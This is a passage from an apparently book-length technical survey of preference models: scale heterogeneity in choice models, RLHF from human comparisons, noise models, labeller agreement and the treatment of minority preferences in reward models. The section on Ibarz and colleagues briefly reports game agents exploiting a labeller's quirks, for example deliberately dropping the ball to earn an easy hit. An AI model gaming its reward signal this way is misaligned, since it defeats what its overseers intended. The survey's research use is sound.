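The usual version of Fiebig's model assumes that tastes are independent, so only the spread of β can produce a correlation. The estimated spread will therefore reflect any correlation it can fit, whatever the cause. Allowing tastes to be correlated does not help much, because the split between scale and taste then depends on the assumed distributions. The model attributes variation that looks more log-normal than normal to scale, and the rest to taste.

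Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, had already demonstrated the problem with a 2004 Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. With normally distributed, correlated tastes, adding a scale term raised the log-likelihood from −9,653.97 to −9,347.30, a large improvement for one extra parameter, which most analysts would have taken as proof that people differed in scale.

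Hess and Rose then gave the tastes log-normal distributions. Multiplying a log-normal weight by a log-normal β gives another log-normal variable, so the scale term can no longer improve the fit just by changing the shape of the distribution. They fitted one version with correlated tastes and no scale term, and another with independent tastes and a scale term. Their estimates imply the following variances and covariances for the logarithms of the weights that govern choices.

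| | Correlated tastes, no scale term | Independent tastes, scale term |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −9,326.70 | −9,326.45 |
| Variance, travel time | 3.56 | 3.61 |
| Variance, cost | 5.39 | 5.61 |
| Covariance | 3.28 | 3.44 |

The two columns show the same model, and the small differences between them come from simulation error. In the left column, people who care more about time also care more about cost. In the right column, time and cost tastes are unrelated, and some people choose more erratically than others. Both versions fit better than the normal model with its scale term, so the earlier improvement is weak evidence about scale.

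Fiebig and colleagues accept much of the objection. They wrote that scale models and taste models are just different ways of specifying how weights vary across people. They defend their model because it fits well with few parameters, and that defense holds if the model is read as a compact description of the weights. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, also found that scale differences improved the fit when the model included taste differences, but were of limited interest alone. Hess and Rose reply that such gains may come entirely from a more flexible curve. Hess and Train accept that simpler models can be adequate. They cite Keane and Wasi's tests on ten datasets, in which a full set of correlations was often unnecessary, although the best specification varied across datasets.

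Some people choose the same option almost regardless of its features. Fiebig and colleagues did not multiply this general liking for an option by β, because the estimates often diverged when they did. This exception is harder to defend in a model of scale. Hess and Train object that if a person's answers really are noisier, every influence on them must shrink, including the general liking.

The same reasoning applies to the refrigerators. By fixing the price weight, Revelt and Train assumed that customers did not differ in scale, since all of an erratic customer's weights should be smaller, including the one on price. Such a customer could then look like someone who cares little about running costs. If the price weight can vary too, β cancels when we divide the running-cost weight by the price weight, so each person's willingness to pay does not depend on their scale. Ana and Ben would pay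 the same amount for the same saving. This works only because refrigerators have prices. People who compare two chatbot answers usually give up nothing to get the one they prefer, so there is no such common unit.

Better evidence about scale has to come from outside the choices. Hess and Rose recommend linking scale to something measurable, such as the difficulty of the question or a separate measure of how engaged the person was with the survey. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a Dutch study, lets the amount of noise depend on the type of question and its place in the sequence. If the order of questions is random, tastes should be the same on average at the start and at the end, so a drop in consistency along the way is more likely to come from fatigue than from a difference in tastes.

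## Training game-playing agents from comparisons of video clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare short video clips. Others had already learned rewards from comparisons on smaller tasks. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks, and the RLHF that developers later applied to chatbots grew out of their work. Revelt and Train had kept each customer's answers together, but Christiano and colleagues pooled all their contractors' answers and fitted a single reward function to them.

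### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. Programmers usually define the reward themselves, for example as the score of a game. That is hard for a task such as a backflip, which people recognise at once but cannot easily describe in terms of joint angles.

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acted, and a standard learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward. In the second, a program cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person, who could choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". The program discarded the "can't tell" answers and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip. In the third, the reward model learned from the answers collected so far, and the agent trained on its new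 predictions.

The agent needs a reward at every moment, but people judge whole clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a clip's utility is the sum of the rewards of its moments:

R(clip) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k

P(A over B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a sum in place of a single score.

The reward model was an ensemble, usually of three networks, each trained on a different random resample of the answers. The program averaged their predictions and chose the pairs of clips on which they disagreed most for people to compare. This disagreement reflects a shortage of data rather than differences between people, because with unlimited answers all three networks would converge to the same pooled choice rates, even if the contractors were split. Choosing pairs this way made performance worse on some tasks.

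Continuing to ask questions during training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in the table-tennis game Pong but not to score any, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

### What the contractors' answers were worth

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 human answers per task, and on most of them the agents performed nearly as well as with ordinary reinforcement learning. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers per game. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 answers of their own. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question.

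The researchers compared human answers with those of a synthetic labeller, a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. On the robotics tasks, human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones, except on one task, where they were more useful. On Atari, training on 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic answers, or about 3,300. The Atari figure is rough because the researchers trained only one agent per game on human answers.

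They offered three possible explanations: contractors made mistakes, contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with one another, or answers arrived unevenly, bunching in some parts of training. They did not measure how much each contributed.

Random mistakes alone might be enough. If the two clips are equally likely to be better and a person picks the wrong one 8% of the time, each answer carries about 40% less information than it would without mistakes. In a follow-up on nine Atari games, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) observed mistake rates of 5% to 10%. But when they added mistakes at such rates to synthetic answers, the agents did only slightly worse in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and the mistakes did serious damage.

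Ibarz and colleagues also found that some differences between the human labeller's answers and the game's score were not random. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. These answers look like errors if a researcher judges them by the game's score, although the labeller may have given them consistently.

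### A constant chance of a random answer

The Bradley-Terry model implies that people almost never choose the worse item when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because a person can press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time and follow the Bradley-Terry model otherwise. Half of the random answers favour A, so

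P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(R(A) − R(B)) + 0.05

This probability stays between 5% and 95%. The formula would be the same if people followed the Bradley-Terry model but gave the opposite answer 5% of the time.

Suppose the reward model scores clip B higher than clip A by 6, but a contractor chooses A. Under the plain model, the probability of that answer is 0.0025 and the loss is about 6.0. When random answers are included, the probability is 0.052 and the loss is 2.95. The table gives the loss for several gaps and the pull of the answer, which is how fast the loss would fall if training reduced the gap.

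| B's lead when the person chooses A | Loss, plain | Loss, 10% random | Pull, plain | Pull, 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4.02 | 2.72 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 2.95 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Under the plain model, the answers that most contradict the reward model also change it the most. With a constant error rate, an answer that contradicts a predicted reward gap of 6 between two clips has almost no effect, because it is attributed to human error. This is sensible protection against people pressing the wrong key or not paying full attention, as long as their errors are random.

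### Every contractor shares one reward function

Christiano and colleagues used a single reward function for everyone, so they had to treat any lasting difference between contractors as noise. This was less of a problem than it would be for chatbots, because they gave contractors instructions on what counted as good rather than asking what they personally liked. For the one-legged robot, for example, moving to the right came first, and height was only a tiebreaker.

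The assumed error rate can also hide a minority preference. Suppose 95% of people always prefer A and 5% always prefer B. The plain Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of 2.9 to the pooled choice rate. Under the 10% assumption, a pooled rate of 95% is what would result if A were better by an unlimited amount and every choice of B were an error. The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, and only the limits that developers place on the network keep it finite. With a minority of 10%, the assumption raises the gap from 2.2 to 2.8. In both cases the adjustment makes the majority's preference look stronger because it treats the minority's real preferences as errors.

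### Comparisons or scores

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Comparisons also remove individual variation in how generously people score. If Ana gives every clip two points more than Ben does, their scores differ but their comparisons are the same. People may still disagree about which clip is better.

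One part of the 2017 experiments tested whether comparisons or scores were easier to learn from, using a program to supply either comparisons or the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied a great deal, which made the scores hard to predict. On Atari, where the researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither method was consistently better. The results show that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the scores contain no human error, but they don't show whether people compare more consistently than they score.

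*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with 100 people in each. The researchers randomly assigned people either to give a number for every item or to choose the item with the larger number in each pair. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each group was wrong.

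| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

In theory, scores should be at least as good as comparisons, since anyone can derive a comparison from two scores but not the scores from a comparison. The results suggest that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting. However, part of the time saved comes from giving one answer per pair instead of two.

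The other two tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating search results, had no correct answers, so Shah and colleagues instead counted how often people disagreed with one another. Comparing did slightly better here too, with 29% disagreement against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for search results. But this measure counts lasting differences in taste as errors, and we shouldn't expect any question format to remove those differences.

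Even when comparisons are less noisy than scores, they are not always more useful, because each comparison carries at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues proved that if n answers are spread evenly over d items, the average squared error of either method shrinks in proportion to d/n. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how noisy the two kinds of answer are and on the range of the true values, but not on the number of items or answers. Their bounds are too loose to give an exact threshold for choosing between the methods. In a test with five people per method, comparisons roughly halved the squared error for city distances, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but comparisons ranked the paragraphs more accurately.

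The researchers advise trying both methods on a few questions with known answers. Developers can do this for distances between cities, but they can hardly do it for the quality of a poem.

Comparisons are also poor at conveying how much better one clip is than another. Ibarz and colleagues had this problem with the submarine game Seaquest, where the labels did not capture how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies.

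For language models, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* tries to add the strength of each preference to the comparison. Five labellers said how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which answer won. The amounts clearly contain information that the plain labels lack, although a model should have some advantage when it is tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. The money was hypothetical, and the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This puts everyone on the same scale by assuming that all labellers care equally overall.

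The extra detail may matter less for ranking whole models. In *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a business language model, annotators score each of two answers from 1 to 5 and then say whether one is slightly or much better. Using the strength of preference did not change the models' ranking, but it made annotators more confident in their answers. A ranking depends on totals over hundreds of questions, whereas a reward model has to compare the sizes of individual improvements.

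People disagree whether they rate answers or compare them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contains both kinds of judgment, 31,250 in total, made by humans on answers to open-ended questions. The amount of disagreement among 25 ratings of the same answer varied widely from one answer to the next, and the comparisons also varied.

### Simulated labellers with different faults

A constant error rate is only one guess about how people make mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested others by building simulated labellers, called teachers, each an otherwise perfect labeller with one fault or habit.

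| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with more reward |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one |

The 2017 noise model combines Stoc with a milder version of Mistake that errs 5% of the time. Myopic instead gives the last ten steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the total weight. A Myopic labeller can be perfectly consistent, so asking more questions will not average out this bias.

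Lee and colleagues used these teachers to train two existing algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. The agents generally learned well from Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, they learned better from Skip and Equal than from Oracle, which answered every question perfectly. Forcing people to choose when they see no real difference may therefore be worse than letting them say so, at least for this kind of robot.

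The researchers also tried to correct for wrong answers and found only marginal gains. They describe their correction as following the 2017 work, but it changes the label instead of the prediction. The target is 0.95 instead of 1 for the chosen clip, and 0.05 instead of 0 for the rejected clip. An answer that contradicts a gap of 6 still has a loss of 5.7 and a pull of 0.95, compared with 2.95 and 0.04 under the 2017 formula. The marginal gains are therefore not evidence against the constant error rate.

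Later researchers have reused these teachers, for example to test *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences. The teachers are convenient because their true reward is known and their answers cost nothing. But each experiment has a single teacher with a single true reward, so even when that teacher makes mistakes, the agent never has to learn from people who want different things.

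### Judging the result or the decision

The 2017 model also assumes that people compare the total reward earned in each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that people often judge something else. Suppose a van loses one point per step until it reaches its destination, which is five steps away. In one clip it moves two steps closer, and in the other it moves two steps further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, although nearly everyone would surely prefer the first.

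Their alternative uses regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward the agent could still collect from that point. At the start V is −5. After two good steps it is −3, which gives a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two bad steps it is −7, and the regret is 4. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model with regret in place of reward, they choose the first clip with probability σ(4), or 98%.

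The answer to this question is pure chance under the partial-return model but almost certain under the regret model. How much of a person's behaviour counts as noise therefore depends on what the analyst thinks the person is comparing.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people who knew the true rewards. They taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for road surfaces, coins and roadblocks. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On preferences held back for testing, the average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means partial return typically assigned a probability of 54% to the preference a person actually gave, and regret assigned 57%.

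The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers very well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because a "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. The analysis also fitted one scale factor for all 50 people, so differences in how carefully they answered add to the remaining loss.

The choice of model also affects whether preferences can reveal the zero point of the reward. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the partial-return model's predictions unchanged, provided both clips have the same length. This is harmless for a chatbot answer, as the first section explained. But if the van gets +1 per step instead of −1, the best plan is to keep driving and never arrive. Regret changes when the best plan changes, so preferences based on regret can be used to distinguish the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem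 by removing early endings from their tasks, although their stated reason was that the endings gave away information about the goal.

With enough human answers, both the regret model and the partial return model led to near-optimal driving. With small datasets, the regret model did so more often, even though the researchers had chosen some of the questions to help the partial return model. Without those questions, the partial return model did worse than random driving.

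Regret also makes a strong assumption, since people must know the best course of action to see how far a clip falls short of it. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires labellers to understand how the whole environment works, and proposes a model between the two. The delivery game also had no randomness, so the experiment could not distinguish people who judged the driver's decisions from people who judged how much the van's prospects had improved. These judgements can differ when chance is involved, as when someone makes a bad decision to buy a lottery ticket but wins.

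### Changing how people answer

Labellers can also agree with one another and still contradict the reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study in which five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's true total reward displayed above it as a tiebreaker. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The study is too small and narrow to show how often this happens in general. But assuming a constant error rate means treating these answers as random mistakes, when they probably reflect a shared view of good movement.

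Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the model rather than the reverse. Some participants saw the partial return or regret of each clip, and others received training in judging clips by one of these measures. Both methods brought answers close to the intended model. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some models in some settings. When trained participants moved to a new game, the training failed for one of the models, possibly because the task had become too tiring.

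If wording and training can change which criterion people use, two labellers who want the same thing may disagree because they understood the question differently. The 2017 instructions already leaned towards partial return, since contractors had to judge only what they saw in the clip. It is unclear how well this worked, because Christiano and colleagues did not report how often contractors agreed. Later chatbot projects did measure agreement.

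For most chatbot training, the choice between partial return and regret makes little difference. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that the two models are equivalent when both clips start from the same point and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part. Two complete answers to the same prompt roughly fit that description. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the choice to matter when developers train on longer tasks, where a labeller may have to judge part of a conversation before its outcome is known.

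## How often labellers of chatbot answers agree

The developers who brought RLHF to language models measured how often their labellers agreed. Most of their figures lie between 60% and 80%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. The figures are not directly comparable because they measure agreement between different groups of people.

### Who agreed with whom

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers to pick the best of several texts. When the texts were summaries, a labeller and a researcher made the same choice only 38% of the time. That is better than 38% agreement on a choice between two texts, because random choices among several options would match less than half the time. Still, the trained model wrote summaries that the labellers liked and the researchers thought fairly poor.

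Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore supervised their labellers much more closely. The labellers compared two short summaries of a Reddit post. New labellers practised on a shared set of comparisons, and the researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labellers could ask questions in a chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls.

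In the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time, and a labeller agreed with a researcher about 73% of the time. On summaries from one small model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points respectively, so the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of their disagreement probably came from oversights, such as a missed detail that a colleague could point out. Firm differences in taste should be harder to resolve through discussion, although people sometimes just give in.

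In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a user might ask, and used it to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Nine answers give 36 pairs, but these are far from independent because they all come from one person's ranking. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, so they grouped the pairs by prompt and averaged the loss over each group.

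The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same companies but without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. This is surprising, because the screening partly selected people who agreed with the researchers, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. The two groups may have judged different answers. The contractors also had to guess what the writer of each prompt had wanted, so some of them may have disagreed about the writer's wishes rather than their own.

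For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic let crowdworkers largely decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers selected them for the quality of their writing and conversations rather than for agreement. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of a sample of roughly 320 comparisons. The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. They also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the labels overstate how decided the workers were.

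| Data | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | A labeller and a researcher | 73% |
| Reddit summaries, one small model | Two researchers | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two screened labellers | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Two unscreened labellers | 77.3% |
| Anthropic conversations | A crowdworker and a researcher | about 63% |

Agreement also depends on the kind of task. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, includes four human labels for each pair of answers. All 16 annotators had correctly judged at least nine of ten easy pairs before they started. Even so, one annotator agreed with the others only 59.5% to 74.3% of the time, depending on which of eleven kinds of task they were judging.

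### The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy

Let m be the share of labellers who choose the more popular answer to a question. Two random labellers agree if they both choose that answer or both choose the other one, so

agreement = m² + (1 − m)²

With m = 0.84, this gives 0.706 + 0.026 = 0.73. If every question had the same split, 73% agreement would imply an 84% majority on each. Even a perfect predictor, which would always pick the more popular answer, would match a new label only 84% of the time.

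Real datasets mix easy questions with contested ones, which lowers this ceiling. All three datasets below have the same agreement rate.

| Questions in the dataset | Agreement between two labellers | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All split 84 to 16 | 73% | 84% |
| Half split 95 to 5, half split 67 to 33 | 73% | 81% |
| 46% unanimous, 54% split 50 to 50 | 73% | 73% |

The first and last rows give the limits on the ceiling. It can't be lower than the 73% agreement rate, because copying another labeller's answer would match a new label that often. It can't be higher than 84%, because variation between questions adds more to agreement than to the ceiling.

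The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of the labels from the people whose data they had trained on. If the agreement rate of 72.6% applies to the same kind of comparisons, the highest accuracy a model could reach is between 72.6% and 83.6%, which would put the reward models between 0.2 and 11.2 percentage points below it.

Collecting several labels per question narrows the range. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often a labeller agreed with one other labeller, with the majority of at least three others, and with the study's larger reward model.

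| Source of the summaries | One other labeller | Majority of other labellers | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before RLHF | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Larger model, before RLHF | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Larger model, after RLHF | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| Larger model, news articles | 66.9% | 74.5% | 66.5% |

In the first row, the ceiling is at least about 74%, based on the majority's success, and below about 81%, based on the agreement rate of 68.6%. The reward model was therefore roughly as good as one labeller but probably 4 to 10 points below the best possible. The standard errors are about 2 points in this row, and 6 to 8 points for the two comparisons between people in the third row.

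Agreement was lowest on summaries from the model trained with RLHF. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their reward model's accuracy, which was 74% on replies from their earliest chatbot, 70% on replies that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on replies from chatbots trained with RLHF. They concluded that good replies are harder to tell apart. People presumably find this harder too, which would lower the highest accuracy a reward model could reach, so 67% on the newest data could be as good a result as 74% on the oldest.

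The ceiling applies only to a predictor that doesn't know who is answering. If Ana always prefers the shorter answer and Ben always prefers the longer one, a predictor that knows which of them is answering can be right every time. If both of them are wavering, knowing who is answering doesn't improve the prediction. All of the rates above compare different people, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous labels cannot distinguish these two cases.

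Ouyang and colleagues tested whether groups of labellers differed by dividing their labellers into five groups, training reward models on four, and predicting the labels of the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for the held-out group, so the groups had broadly similar preferences on average. But this is weak evidence about how much individuals differ. If every group contained the same mixture of people who like long answers and people who like short ones, accuracy might not have fallen at all.

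### What labellers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four labellers compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five labellers scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. The researchers called a pair diverging if labellers preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Labellers had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of the pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

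These shares alone are not evidence of lasting disagreement. Four people who all want the same thing, but who each choose the better answer with probability 0.84, would be unanimous only about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the diverging pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
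|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

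In one unclear prompt, the user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed the command prompt such a server would show. Both answers are reasonable readings of the request.

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelling errors. Their examples make this plausible, but they classified disagreements by how the answers differed, which doesn't show why a labeller chose one. If a labeller chose carelessly between a long and a short answer, the disagreement would still be classified under "length and detail". Even a labeller who chooses carefully may want more detail on one day than on another. The classification was also uncertain. When three of the researchers sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance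 and 1 is perfect.

In one comparison from Stiennon and colleagues, labellers disagreed about two summaries of a Reddit post, with sensible reasons on both sides. The post's writer was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and about her bridal party. One summary covered both worries but claimed she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite said. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

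Evidence also suggests that some labels are poor. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five ratings per answer. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was only 0.32, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the workers' average, at 0.58. When the researchers reviewed cases where the workers and o3 disagreed, they tended to side with o3, perhaps because the workers lacked expertise or time. Because the workers rated answers rather than comparing them, some of their disagreement may come from how generously each one scored.

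### How reward models score contested pairs

A reward model should give two answers similar scores if people are evenly split between them. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that the score gaps on diverging pairs were much like those on pairs with strong agreement. They then tested whether a small gap could identify pairs with significant preferences on both sides, by measuring how often a random pair of this kind had a smaller gap than a random pair of any other kind. The 0.46 result on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2 were both slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

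These models were trained on the majority label for each pair. Training on every individual label instead gave 0.44 and 0.49, so keeping the minority's labels alone did not solve the problem.

This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' finding that their helpfulness model's probabilities were very well calibrated. When the model predicted 75% for an answer, labellers chose that answer about 75% of the time. But calibration is a property of averages, so a well-calibrated model can give the same prediction for contested and unanimous pairs. If labellers are unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the other half, a model that predicts 75% for the popular answer in every pair is perfectly calibrated, because the average of 100% and 50% is 75%.

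Even an ideal score gap would not distinguish shared indifference from strong but opposite views. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that gives each answer a mean score and a spread, and combined the spreads with the formula from Thurstone's law of 1927. They set the correlation between two answers from the share of labellers who called the pair a tie, reasoning that people judge similar answers similarly. The new model identified contested pairs modestly better than the ordinary model, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual labels just as accurately. As with Thurstone's spreads, a large spread could mean either that labellers disagree or that everyone is unsure.

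Replacing the human labeller with a language model does not avoid the problem of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge the same pairs, with the option of a tie. On MultiPref, it chose a winner about as often when people's preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they strongly agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed over whether the chatbot should have refused a request, the model chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

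### Treating disagreement as mislabelling

Many researchers start from the opposite assumption, that there is one correct label and some of the recorded labels are wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe labelling in two steps. A person first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and then distraction or tampering flips the label with probability ε. If the reward model gives the recorded label a probability of p before any flip, the probability of seeing that label is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and the loss becomes

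loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The 2017 assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time is the special case ε = 0.05.

Xu and colleagues compare this loss with two other corrections. Label smoothing sets the target for the chosen answer to 1 − ε, as Lee and colleagues did with their simulated teachers. A debiased loss increases the weight of every label so that the flipped ones cancel out on average. The table shows how strongly one label shifts the scores in its direction when ε = 0.1.

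| Probability the model gives the label | No correction | Label smoothing | Debiased loss | Flip-rate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

Label smoothing stops the model from becoming too confident, so the pull in the first row is negative. Of the three corrections, only the flip-rate loss almost ignores a label that looks wrong.

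Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 10% more flipped labels, meaning labels that mistakenly mark the worse answer as better, reduced a trained model's win rate by 30%. They prove that with unlimited data and correct flip rates, their loss leads to the same reward model as clean labels would. Flip rates are hard to know, and using a single rate for every pair is unrealistic, so they estimate one for each pair from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable the text is, and the model's own scores.

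Xu and colleagues include the difference in length in their estimate of the flip rate because longer answers are harder to judge, which may lead to more errors. But Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common source of disagreement and treated it as a matter of taste. If most labellers like detailed answers and a minority consistently prefers short ones, the estimated flip rate could rise on exactly the pairs where the minority disagrees. If it rises above 0.5, the loss reverses the label, so a vote for the short answer counts as a vote for the long one.

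The simplest way to handle doubtful labels is to discard them. HelpSteer2's original release left out pairs with high disagreement, publishing about 10,000 of the 12,000. Stiennon and colleagues tried discarding low-confidence labels and leaving out workers with poor agreement, but neither filter improved their reward model. The low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still helped. A label that is right 65% of the time still contains information, and a reward model can average over thousands of such labels.

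### What happens to a real minority

Suppose 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, and three of them label each of many similar pairs. The common ways of handling the labels then have the following effects.

| Treatment | Fitted chance of choosing A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every label | 70% | 0.85 |
| Assume a 10% flip rate | 75% | 1.10 |
| Use the majority of three | 78% | 1.29 |
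| Keep only unanimous pairs | 93% | 2.54 |

Three people all choose A with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all choose B with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so A wins 93% of the unanimous pairs. Keeping only these pairs triples the reward gap. The three in ten who prefer B appear to be fewer than one in ten, and training a language model on this reward pushes it much more strongly to ignore their preference.

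If everyone prefers A and 30% of the labels are slips, the same filter improves the data, because the true preference for A is even stronger than 93%. The labels are identical in both situations, so deciding how to treat them requires other knowledge about the task and the labellers.

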